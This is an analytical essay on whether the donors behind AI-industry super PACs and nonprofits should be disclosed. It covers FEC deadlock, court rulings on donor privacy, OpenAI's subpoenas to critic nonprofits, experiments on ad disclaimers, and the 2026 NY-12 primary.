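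The FEC may soon regain its quorum. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on party lines on 1 December. The full Senate was due to vote on them on the evening of 7 December. If both take office, the commission will have exactly four members, and all four will have to agree before it can investigate anyone. The three Republicans who favoured the narrower test for subcontractors have left, so the AI complaint's outcome may depend on whether Stow and Woodson share their view.

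Campaign Legal Center has also been able to go to court since early September. If the FEC does not act on a complaint within 120 days, the filer can ask a federal court to declare the delay unlawful. If the FEC still does nothing, the filer can sue the accused group directly. Trey Trainor, one of the departed Republican commissioners, called such lawsuits one of his biggest concerns and estimated that there were close to 100 when he left, according to NOTUS.

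Congress could make the FEC less prone to deadlock. The For the People Act, which passed the House in 2019 and 2021 but died in the Senate, would have given the agency five members instead of six and let its chief lawyer open investigations unless a majority of commissioners objected. The main objection is that an odd number of members could let one party use the agency against the other, which the even split was meant to prevent. Trump's firing of Weintraub makes that risk harder to dismiss. But deadlock can also harm the accused. If Think Big and American Mission did report their payments correctly, they have had no way to get the FEC to confirm it.

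## Is there a good case for keeping donors anonymous?

Laws that let outsiders trace more political money, such as the DISCLOSE Act, would also take privacy away from donors who have done nothing wrong. Since the civil rights era, American courts have protected that privacy for people who join or fund a cause, but have mostly refused it to people who pay for election campaigns. AI groups fund both causes and campaigns, sometimes through a single nonprofit, so the strength of their case for keeping donors anonymous depends on what the money paid for.

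### The argument from retaliation

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, from the state, and a state court ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members. The NAACP offered the names of its officers but withheld those of ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the penalty in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). The NAACP had shown that some members whose names had been revealed in the past lost their jobs or faced threats of violence. Alabama replied that private citizens, not the state, had done those things. The Court rejected this argument because the citizens could act only once the state had forced the NAACP to disclose the names.

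In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court applied similar reasoning to charities' donors, even though only officials were supposed to see the names. California had required charities that raised money in the state to submit Schedule B, the confidential list of large donors that they file with the IRS. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, yet the trial judge found that investigators had used the schedules in only five of 540 investigations over ten years. California had also accidentally published nearly 2,000 of the schedules on its website.

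The Court voted six to three to strike down the rule for all charities. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that California did not need donors' names from every charity to catch a few frauds, because it could request them from a particular charity once it had a reason to investigate. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that many donors don't mind publicity and that the Court should have exempted only groups whose donors faced a real risk.

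A targeted request for names can also deter donors. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion group whose donor records New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed. The state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had wrongly believed the centres provided abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026). The justices held that an official demand for names "is enough to discourage reasonable individuals from associating with a group", as quoted in Alliance Defending Freedom's *9-0 US Supreme Court*, a press release from the winning side. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* explains that this applies even if only officials would see the names.

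The Supreme Court let First Choice challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026). That holding was narrower than the finding of a likely First Amendment violation reported in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026). First Choice had support across political lines. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* quotes the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union's New Jersey branch, which disagrees with First Choice on policy, as saying that such subpoenas "put all advocacy at risk".

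Much of the harm that these cases describe is invisible, because people who decide not to give never appear in a lawsuit or an FEC report. A court that demands proof of retaliation will miss those who were too afraid to donate. Donors also can't withdraw their names once they are public, and they can't predict who will hold power in five years or which causes will be unpopular by then. Someone who supports an AI safety group today may later want a job at an AI company, and a donor to Build American AI may later face neighbours who are angry about a data centre.

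### Why courts treat election money differently

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the law that makes federal campaigns name their donors. It accepted that disclosure would deter some people from giving, but held that the public had good reasons to want the names. Disclosure helps voters see whose interests a candidate is likely to serve, discourages corrupt bargains, and helps officials enforce contribution limits. The first reason, which lawyers call the informational interest, matters most for super PACs, because they can accept unlimited contributions.

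The Court allowed an exception for minor parties that can show a reasonable probability that their donors would face threats, harassment or reprisals if named. The Socialist Workers Party won this exemption in Ohio in 1982, with evidence that employers had fired its members and that the FBI had spied on it.

*Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed companies to spend on elections, also upheld disclosure requirements, by eight votes to one. The conservative nonprofit Citizens United wanted to advertise its film attacking Hillary Clinton without naming the ads' funders. It argued that Congress could require disclosure only for messages that amounted to telling people how to vote. The Court disagreed, reasoning that voters benefit from knowing who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election, and that disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

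Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter on this point, wrote that opponents of Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, had used public donor records to find its supporters. Some of those supporters, he wrote, had received death threats or lost their jobs.

The courts' distinction makes sense because voters have to choose between candidates by a fixed date, and the winner gains power that may be useful to the people who paid for the campaign. Readers can judge an argument about chip exports on its merits, whoever funded it, and nobody takes office as a result. But legislators also need to know who is behind the pressure on them, and for that reason the Supreme Court let Congress require paid lobbyists to disclose their funding in 1954. An issue ad that praises a congressman may also earn his gratitude much as a campaign ad would.

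When a 501(c)(4) does both kinds of work, judges have tended to look at what each gift was for. In *Van Hollen v. FEC* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the rule that a nonprofit buying television ads near an election must name only the donors who gave to fund those ads. The court reasoned that a person might give to a cancer charity for research without supporting its political ads, so naming that person as a backer of the ads would mislead voters.

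Courts have also allowed some rules that require disclosure of a donor's own donors. In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), another appeals court refused to block a San Francisco rule that applies when one of a committee's largest donors is itself a committee. The first committee's campaign ads must then also name the second committee's largest donors.

On this reasoning, Congress could probably require Public First Action to name the people behind the money it gave its super PACs, and Build American AI to name those behind any money it gave its own super PAC. Congress would have much more trouble justifying a requirement to name people who paid only for Public First Action's policy work, or only for Build American AI's data-centre ads that mention no candidate.

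### OpenAI's subpoenas

The best-documented demand for AI donors' names came from OpenAI, not a government. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing to stop the company's conversion from nonprofit control to a for-profit business. In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of repeated attacks on the company, including a "fake takeover bid" (OpenAI, 2025). The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to ask who had been working with Musk.

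Field reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) that by 20 October at least seven nonprofits had revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. They were Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the campaign group Ekō, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). All had criticized OpenAI's restructuring.

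#### What OpenAI wanted

Jason Kwon of OpenAI published the nine requests that the company had sent to Encode. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, a blogger hostile to the company, transcribes them. Six concerned Musk, people or groups that OpenAI thought might be working with him, or bids to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which went much further, OpenAI asked for the identity of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with the amount and date of each gift, and for everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance and on SB 53, a California AI safety bill that was still under negotiation.

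The Midas Project, a watchdog run by Tyler Johnston, received similar demands for its funding sources and for documents about OpenAI's structure. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public it had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills.

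Kwon said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and its funding "has not been fully disclosed", so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. Other groups had also campaigned against the restructuring, and Kwon said some of them had formed suddenly. He said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the main aim was to learn who funded the groups and whether those backers owned stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

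The groups denied any link to Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics, as Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked him about Musk, he would have answered "man I wish". The Midas Project's tax return showed that it had raised less than $75,000 the previous year, which made a secret billionaire backer unlikely. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that the Midas Project had existed for 19 months when Kwon called it newly formed. The San Francisco Foundation said that it had told OpenAI months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk.

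#### Were the demands reasonable?

OpenAI's general suspicion had some basis. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, whose grants include one to Encode, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Tallinn's ties to Encode and Anthropic are close to the kind of link O'Leary described, but they do not show that he or Anthropic directed Encode's work. Tallinn had published the grant, so OpenAI did not need a subpoena to find it.

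The breadth of the demands is harder to defend. Michael Page, a former litigator, pointed out that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit. It had filed a friend-of-the-court brief, as nonprofits often do, and the brief already included funding information. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed one. Page accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence of harassment by Musk, but only through narrow requests based on some evidence. Page had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring alongside several of the groups. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, also told Field that it was "really hard" to see how possible funding from Musk was relevant to the case.

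The First Amendment restrains only governments, but a company that issues a subpoena is using a court's power. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a case about Proposition 8, the federal appeals court that covers California limited what private litigants can demand from political campaigns. When disclosure would deter people from taking part, the litigant has to show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. OpenAI would probably have struggled to justify asking Encode to name every donor, since at most it needed to know about those connected to Musk or another competitor.

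In August 2025 a judge in the Musk case said the court was reconsidering its decision to let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's takeover plans, after seeing how much the company was asking for. By 29 August a magistrate judge had temporarily blocked further discovery into the bid and any role Meta had played in it, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

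#### How the subpoenas ended

Encode objected and handed over no documents, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied. Kwon largely agreed, writing that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he added. Johnston also had not produced everything OpenAI wanted, at least by late October. Less is known about how the other groups responded, but none has publicly reported giving OpenAI a list of its donors, and there is no known ruling on whether OpenAI was entitled to one. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

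The demands did damage even though they produced no names. Encode has three full-time employees, and Calvin estimated that free legal help had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston called this another way of constraining speech. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

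These harms only partly support the case for donor privacy. Encode and The Midas Project had already criticised OpenAI under their own names, and they were hurt by the legal demand and the publicity rather than by the exposure of a donor. None of the groups has said that OpenAI retaliated against one of the group's funders. But a potential donor to a three-person nonprofit could reasonably worry that a company valued at $500 billion might obtain their name.

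#### Tesla Place

Secrecy about donors also caused problems, because it left OpenAI to guess. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI took the name as a sign of a connection to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* identifies the chair as Jeffrey Gardner, who prepares people for the law school entrance test. OpenAI called Gardner a "prop" used to "hide the true identity" of an opponent.

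The company's name came from a street. The Decoder attributes this explanation to the house's owners, an elderly couple who said the street used to be called Tesla Street. Gizmodo attributes it to Gardner and says he used to live on that street. Both rely on reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

The company's name was weak evidence even before anyone explained it. People often name property companies after an address, and a billionaire trying to hide would be unlikely to use his own best-known brand. The Standard got the explanation by asking for it. Still, if CANI had published its donors, OpenAI would have had little reason to investigate who owned the house of CANI's chair.

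### Which donors have reason to be afraid?

A super PAC must report where its donors work, so employees of AI companies fear that a manager could search FEC records for staff who funded the other side. Achiam thought even criticising the subpoenas was "possibly a risk to my whole career". California law forbids employers to punish staff for political activity, but it can't easily stop a manager from quietly passing someone over for promotion, or another company from rejecting them.

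Some staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have still given to the Public First network's super PACs under their own names. Anthropic's staff probably took less of a risk, since their employer openly supports the network. Fear does not deter everyone, then, but colleagues who kept their money or gave it to the nonprofit instead would not appear in the records.

Small donors have the best claim to privacy. They have less money to protect themselves with, and voters learn almost nothing about who influences a super PAC by seeing who gave it $300. Even a modest gift can have consequences for the donor years later. Brendan Eich, who was not an ordinary small donor, gave $1,000 to the Proposition 8 campaign in 2008. Six years later he became chief executive of the software company Mozilla, and he resigned within two weeks, after protests over the donation.

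For large companies, the most serious risk of disclosure is retaliation by officials, who can withhold contracts or step up inspections. The First Amendment forbids officials from doing this to punish a donation. Companies may also fear boycotts such as QuitGPT, but consumers have a right to boycott a company over its politics, and *Citizens United* upheld disclosure partly so that citizens and shareholders could respond to corporate spending. Meta and Anthropic both fund political groups openly despite these risks. A company's interest in the outcome is also one of the things voters most need to know when they judge its message.

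Billionaires can pay for lawyers and security, and losing a job would not ruin them, but publicity can still change what they do. Greg Brockman and his wife dropped their second gift to Leading the Future after months of criticism. The critics were objecting to how the couple had used their money, which is the kind of response disclosure is supposed to make possible, although supporters of donor privacy could call the couple's decision a chilling effect.

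Even wealthy donors can face threats of violence. Someone attacked Sam Altman's home with a firebomb, though nothing connects that attack to a political donation. Super PAC reports include donors' addresses. Voters don't need to know a donor's street to judge who is paying for an ad, so the FEC could leave it out of the public copy.

### Disclosing some of the donors or some of the money

Congress could protect the privacy of most small donors by raising the threshold at which a super PAC has to name them, which is now $200 a year. Raising it to $10,000, the figure in the DISCLOSE Act, would hide very little of the money in the AI networks. By 30 September 2026, ten people had given all but about $100,000 of the money that the Public First network's super PACs received from individuals, and the other side relied almost entirely on four. The higher threshold would have allowed the OpenAI employee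 who gave $5,000 to the Public First network to stay anonymous.

A higher threshold would not protect an employee who gives $100,000. Large donors would also be tempted to split their gifts among relatives or companies to stay below it, so the law would have to count money from the same source together. A higher threshold also would not help readers when the donor is a nonprofit.

Another option is to require donors' names only for money spent on elections, whichever organisation spends it. This follows the courts' distinction, and it would protect people who fund research, lawsuits or a campaign for a bill. Its main weakness is that an anonymous gift for policy work can free other donors' money for a super PAC, as Anthropic's restricted gifts may have done. The rule also would not have revealed who was funding the criticism of OpenAI's restructuring, which OpenAI had asked about, because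 the criticism was not part of an election campaign.

Groups could answer that kind of question without publishing their donor lists. A nonprofit could state whether any large donor works for an AI company or owns a significant stake in one, and have an independent auditor check the statement. Encode made this kind of disclosure when it denied that Musk funded it, but outsiders had to trust the denial without an independent check. An audited statement would have given OpenAI most of the information O'Leary said it wanted, and it would also reassure other readers, who have no subpoena power.

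Congress could write the *Buckley* exemption into any new disclosure law for groups with evidence of serious threats. The exemption works best for organisations whose supporters have already suffered reprisals, as the Socialist Workers Party's had. It is less useful to a new AI group with no such record, or to one employee at a company that otherwise tolerates political giving. A donor also has to decide whether to give before knowing if a court will agree that the danger was real.

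Setting a threshold and limiting disclosure to election money would work well together. Public First Action would have to name the large donors behind its super PAC transfers. But Encode would not have to name anyone who funded its work on SB 53, and The Midas Project could keep the funders of its research on OpenAI private.

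## Does learning who paid change what voters think?

Courts uphold donor disclosure in elections largely because they assume that voters use the information. Political scientists have tested this by showing people an ad, or a pair of candidates, and varying what they disclose about the funding. The information often changed people's opinions, usually modestly. Naming a group's donors tended to make its ads less persuasive. Telling people that the donors were secret had a larger negative effect in some experiments and almost none in another, depending on how the researchers told them.

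### Trusted strangers and suspicious secrets

Suppose a voter sees an ad from the Lakeside Voters Fund, the invented super PAC, attacking a congressman. If the ad came from the congressman's opponent, the voter would know the sponsor had something to gain, and if it came from a famous lobby, the voter might already dislike the sponsor. But the voter knows nothing against the Fund, and its name suggests a group of concerned neighbours. The Fund may therefore be more persuasive than a sponsor the voter recognises. If so, secrecy helps the donors by letting them advertise through a group that voters have no reason to distrust.

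Secrecy could also backfire, because a voter who learns that the Fund's donors are anonymous may wonder what they have to hide and think worse of the ad or the candidate it helps.

A group with an unfamiliar name might win voters' trust while they aren't thinking about its donors, then lose it when a journalist or an opponent points out that the donors are hidden.

### Unknown groups against known sponsors

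Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov tested attack ads in a fictitious race on a large, geographically representative sample of American adults. They found that ads from unknown independent groups were more effective, on balance, than ads from candidates, as Washington Monthly (2012) reported.

*Attacks without Consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three experiments in which people saw negative ads that were identical except for the sponsor. According to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, people thought worst of the candidate an ad favored when they believed that candidate had sponsored it, and best when they believed an outside group had.

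*Attacks without Consequence?* gives as the most likely reason for this pattern that many voters don't connect a candidate with ads sponsored by a party or group. That is a simpler explanation than voters trusting groups they don't know. The candidate benefits from the attack without being blamed for it. A well-known group could shield the candidate from blame as well as an unknown one, so naming the people behind the group might not remove the advantage. Dowling and Wichowsky warned that "greater disclosure of ideological interests may not completely offset the group advantage".

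A better test of trust compares an unknown group with a well-known one. *Reading the Fine Print*, a study of issue ads, cites several experiments in which unknown groups tended to be persuasive. In one, people saw the same ad credited to a candidate, a well-known lobby or an unknown group. The ad was most persuasive when credited to the unknown group, apparently because people found that group more credible. This experiment is the most direct support for the trusted-stranger idea.

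The idea may apply even more strongly to issue ads. Groups that buy them often choose names that suggest ordinary citizens, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes", and form for a single campaign, so audiences can't judge them by earlier ones. Federal rules require many ads to name their sponsor, but this seems to do little to make viewers wary. In a policy brief on state disclosure laws, Lesenyie reports that ads with the federal-style disclaimer mostly performed no differently from ads with no disclosure.

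### What happens when people learn the donors' names

In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed 1,213 people a real ad by American Crossroads, a super PAC that Karl Rove co-founded. The ad attacked Robin Carnahan, the Democrat in Missouri's 2010 Senate race. They then gave some participants a list of the group's five largest donors and the amount each had given, while others read news articles about the group. Afterwards, all participants said which candidate they supported.

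Raw Story (2013) reported that the list made the ad less effective but did not say by how much. A news article that named the top donors had no apparent effect. Dowling and Wichowsky compared the list to the nutritional information on food packaging, which people may notice because it is short and direct.

*Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) later tested putting the names in the ad itself. In March 2016, the study recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about an invented state senator, Mike Erickson, rated him on a five-point scale, and watched a professionally made ad attacking him. They then rated him again and said how they would vote.

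The researchers changed only the words at the end of the ad. In one version, a narrator said that an invented group, USA Forward, had paid for it. A second version also named the group's top donors, including Ted Clayton ($3 million) and Telanova Technologies ($1.1 million). In a third, the narrator said that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors". Some participants instead heard that Erickson's opponent had paid for the ad, and others heard no disclaimer.

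Every version of the ad, whoever sponsored it, lowered Erickson's average rating by more than a point, and only 16% of all participants said they would vote for him. The ad hurt him least when his opponent sponsored it. It hurt him somewhat less when people heard the donors' names than when there was no disclaimer, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants were reliably more willing to vote for him after hearing the donors' names than after hearing that the group kept them secret, but not reliably more willing than after hearing only the group's name.

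A legislator deciding whether to require donors' names in ads needs that last comparison, because most ads now name only the group, but the result was inconclusive. The researchers tested seven versions of the ad, although the paper reports only five. If they divided the participants evenly, about 290 people saw each version. At around 16% support, two groups of that size have to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to stand out from chance. Naming donors could have won Erickson back three or four points, enough to change a close race, and the experiment would probably have missed it. Dowling and colleagues conclude that a top-donor requirement "may be an effective reform", which their results allow for but don't establish.

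It is also unclear what participants learned from the names. Nobody could have had an opinion of Ted Clayton, so participants probably reacted to the fact that a few donors had given millions. But Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), who also found that information about top donors could make a group's ad less effective, found that disclosure gave groups with small donors no advantage over groups with large ones. Any list of donors may be enough to make voters see an unfamiliar group they had trusted as an ordinary interest group.

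### What happens when people learn that the donors are secret

The experiment with the American Crossroads ad also supports the suspicion idea. The ad lost the most force among people who read a news article saying that the group kept its donors secret, more than among people who saw the list of donors.

The one-line version of the same message had little effect in the USA Forward experiment. Heather Gerken, a law professor at Yale, had proposed the line to warn viewers about dark money, and Dowling and colleagues thought it might be too subtle. A clause in a disclaimer goes by in a second or two, too quickly to explain why secrecy might matter, as a news article can. *Learning from Campaign Finance Information* (Wood, 2021) also proposes disclaimers that tell voters when dark money is present in a campaign, but the wording would need testing first.

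The strongest evidence that voters are suspicious of hidden donors concerns candidates, not ads. In *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, Wood (2022) asked 504 people in 2015 about a fictional state senate primary. One candidate, Julia Johnson, had the same ideology score as the participant, while her opponent, Pearl Conley, was usually 20 points more extreme on a scale of 1 to 100. One group saw only this information. The other also saw grades from "nonpartisan transparency advocates". Johnson got a C because groups supporting her let their donors stay anonymous, and Conley got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law requires.

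| Average rating | Without grades | With grades | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, favourability | 55.3 | 45.9 | −9.45 (−13.03 to −5.90) |
| Johnson, likelihood of voting for her | 54.8 | 45.6 | −9.19 (−13.03 to −5.35) |
| Conley, favourability | 55.3 | 59.9 | +4.60 (0.88 to 8.32) |
| Conley, likelihood of voting for her | 58.4 | 62.6 | +4.15 (0.32 to 7.99) |

Participants rated separately how likely they were to vote for Conley and for Johnson, so the differences here are points on a rating scale, not shares of the vote. Conley led by 3.6 points without the grades, which could be chance, and by 17 points with them. The grades therefore widened the gap by about 13 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 18, and about 70% of that came from a drop in Johnson's rating.

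Some of the effect may come from how Wood presented the information. People saw a C beside a rival's A, so they were reacting to the grade as well as to the anonymous donors. The grades also had little competition from the ideology scores. People who saw only those scores rated the two candidates much the same, so the scores evidently mattered little to them.

Wood dealt with several of these problems in a second experiment in 2019. In it, 1,490 people chose between the candidates in six pairs, whose profiles also listed their policies, careers and fundraising. The profiles referred to "groups with anonymous donors" instead of "dark money". Participants chose candidates who discouraged support from such groups 6 percentage points more often than candidates who accepted it (95% confidence interval, 4 to 8). Choices between two otherwise similar candidates would therefore split roughly 56 to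 44.

Voters in both parties reacted this way, Democrats by 7 points and Republicans by 5. The effect was about as strong when people disagreed moderately with the candidate on policy. Breaking disclosure rules hurt candidates much more. Those who had missed filing deadlines or left out contributions lost 12 points compared with those who had complied.

The experiment can't show whether participants were punishing secrecy or rewarding openness. Every candidate they saw had discouraged anonymous money, received it or helped to raise it, so they had no comparison candidate for whom the issue hadn't come up.

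### From a survey to an election

These experiments probably make disclosure look more powerful than it is in a campaign. Most participants judged fictional people from a few facts, whereas a voter may have known a real congressman for ten years. Wood's candidates were also competing within one party, and Wood notes that in a general election, voters learn more from a candidate's party than from disclosure. The findings may therefore apply better to the AI networks' spending than to most campaign spending, since the networks spent mainly on primaries.

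Participants also agreed to watch the whole ad or read the whole profile, whereas someone watching a video at home can look away before the disclaimer. They gave their opinions straight afterwards, so the results don't show whether a donor's name still matters two weeks later, when the voter fills in a ballot.

Real elections offer some evidence, though it is harder to interpret. According to a count of 2014 state races cited by Dowling and colleagues, nonprofits that hid their donors backed the winner or attacked the loser 63% of the time, compared with just under half the time for all independent groups. Secrecy might have helped, or those nonprofits might have picked easier races. Wood cites better evidence from FEC audits. Incumbents lost support at the next election after audits found that they had broken campaign-finance rules. The FEC chose whom to audit at random, so the audited politicians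 should not have differed much from the rest. But the audits revealed violations, whereas accepting help from anonymous donors is usually legal.

None of the experiments described here tested a sponsor from the AI industry. The closest match is a group with a bland name and rich donors, such as USA Forward. But its ad accused Erickson of serving "special interests", which may have made people think about money in politics whichever disclaimer they heard. An AI group's ad may not prompt viewers in this way. American Mission's ad for Chris Gober in Texas, for example, mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Learning that AI investors had paid for it would tell a viewer the ad's purpose as well as its backers. This information could matter more to the viewer than Ted Clayton's name, or less if the viewer already liked Gober.

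Voters also have to come across the information, and although many say they want it, few seem to look for it. In a 2015 survey of 2,000 people that Wood analysed, 36% rated disclosure of a candidate's funding at least as important as every other quality on the list. In an experiment on a ballot measure, the Institute for Justice (2015), a libertarian law firm that opposes many disclosure laws, let some participants choose from 12 newspaper articles, a voter guide and two campaign ads. The items that drew on disclosure data were by far the least chosen, and participants who did view them learned almost nothing about where interest groups stood, while the voter guide was more informative.

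The institute takes this as evidence that disclosure does little for voters. The result is good evidence that voters won't seek out donor data, but weaker evidence that the data are useless, because the experiment measured what people knew about interest groups, not whether they trusted an ad. People could learn nothing about a group's position and still discount its message once they saw who paid for it.

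A requirement to name donors in the ad, like Arizona's, is much closer to what Dowling and colleagues tested than disclosure in an FEC report is. Most voters see a name from an FEC report only if a journalist or a rival campaign repeats it. Even then, it may not change what they think, since the news article naming American Crossroads' donors had no apparent effect on the people who read it.

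## Did secrecy help or hurt each side's credibility?

Secrecy most clearly hurt OpenAI. At least two child-safety groups left a coalition after learning that the company was funding it. Voters mostly heard about donors whose names were already public. Public First Action probably benefited for a time from being vague about Anthropic's gift, but this also made the network look like one company's project.

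The quality of the evidence depends on the audience. Polls and election results provide some evidence about voters, and a few withdrawals show how allied groups reacted. For employees, the evidence is their statements and donations, and for congressional offices there are only anecdotes.

### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). The Democratic incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the winner of the 23 June Democratic primary was very likely to replace him. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. His main rival, assemblyman Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored it and also wanted to pause data centre construction, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

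The networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, about $8.2 million of it against him. Other groups that favour AI safeguards also spent money. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, puts the total from all sides at roughly $27 million, including more than $19 million supporting Bores. Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

Lasher had strong advantages unrelated to AI. His former boss Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to promote him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher was expected to win.

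It is hard to say which network lost. NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Rogelberg thought the group had failed, because Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. Asked about Bores's defeat, Leading the Future co-leader Josh Vlasto told Axios only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

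Nathan Calvin of Encode, which opposes Leading the Future, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. The attacks made Bores nationally known, but his supporters spent more than twice as much as his attackers, and their advertising could explain his rise just as well.

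### Did the funding become a campaign issue?

Both sides made funding an issue. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores. The first, from Leading the Future's super PAC Think Big, said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In one of the two ads supporting him, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors". Rivals on the debate stage pressed Bores about his own industry backing, according to Particle.news' *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary*.

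The line about Trump's donors depended on public records. Mission Local found in FEC filings that Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. In a Manhattan Democratic primary, the gift to MAGA Inc. may have been more damaging than the couple's views on AI. Nobody could have written a similar advertisement about the people behind Public First Action's transfers, because nobody outside the network knew who they were.

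Opponents of the Public First network talked about Anthropic instead. In his victory speech, Lasher addressed "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat and said he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Yet no public record shows that either company paid for advertising in the race. OpenAI denies funding Leading the Future, and Anthropic says its gifts could not be used to influence elections. Transformer had reported Anthropic's restriction in April, but Lasher's audience in June had probably never heard of it.

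In New York, the identified donors were the liability for both sides. Anthropic took some of the blame that might otherwise have fallen on Public First Action's anonymous donors. It is unknown whether any of this changed votes, since Bores benefited from the attack on "megadonors" but suffered from the charge that he had corporate backers of his own.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had more success with the same theme. He had refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite pressure from the White House. He spent months criticising AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate on the day Bores lost. Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic", though one win in Utah and one close defeat in New York don't support a stronger conclusion.

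Being identified was also useful. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these super PACs spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". Legislators can only heed a warning if they know who sent it and why. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a statement from Bores's campaign that Leading the Future's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. Bores complained before the vote that the spending would deter other lawmakers, according to an AP story in Newsday (2026). Leading the Future therefore had a reason to be open with politicians about its donors and aims, even if it preferred to talk to voters about something else.

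### Advertisements that do not mention AI

Most New Yorkers who saw Leading the Future's later attacks on Bores would not have learned why the group opposed him. In an early advertisement, the group had objected that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, it then stopped talking about AI safety because its position was "wildly unpopular", and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir. The post is a campaign appeal, but the advertisements show the change of subject.

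The same thing happened across the country. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks' super PACs and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Public First's super PACs also ran such ads. In Texas, one promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another promoted the Democrat Colin Allred, with messages friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

This practice hides the purpose of the money even when the donors are public. A viewer could look up Think Big, find Andreessen and Brockman, and still have to work out why they cared about a House race in Utah.

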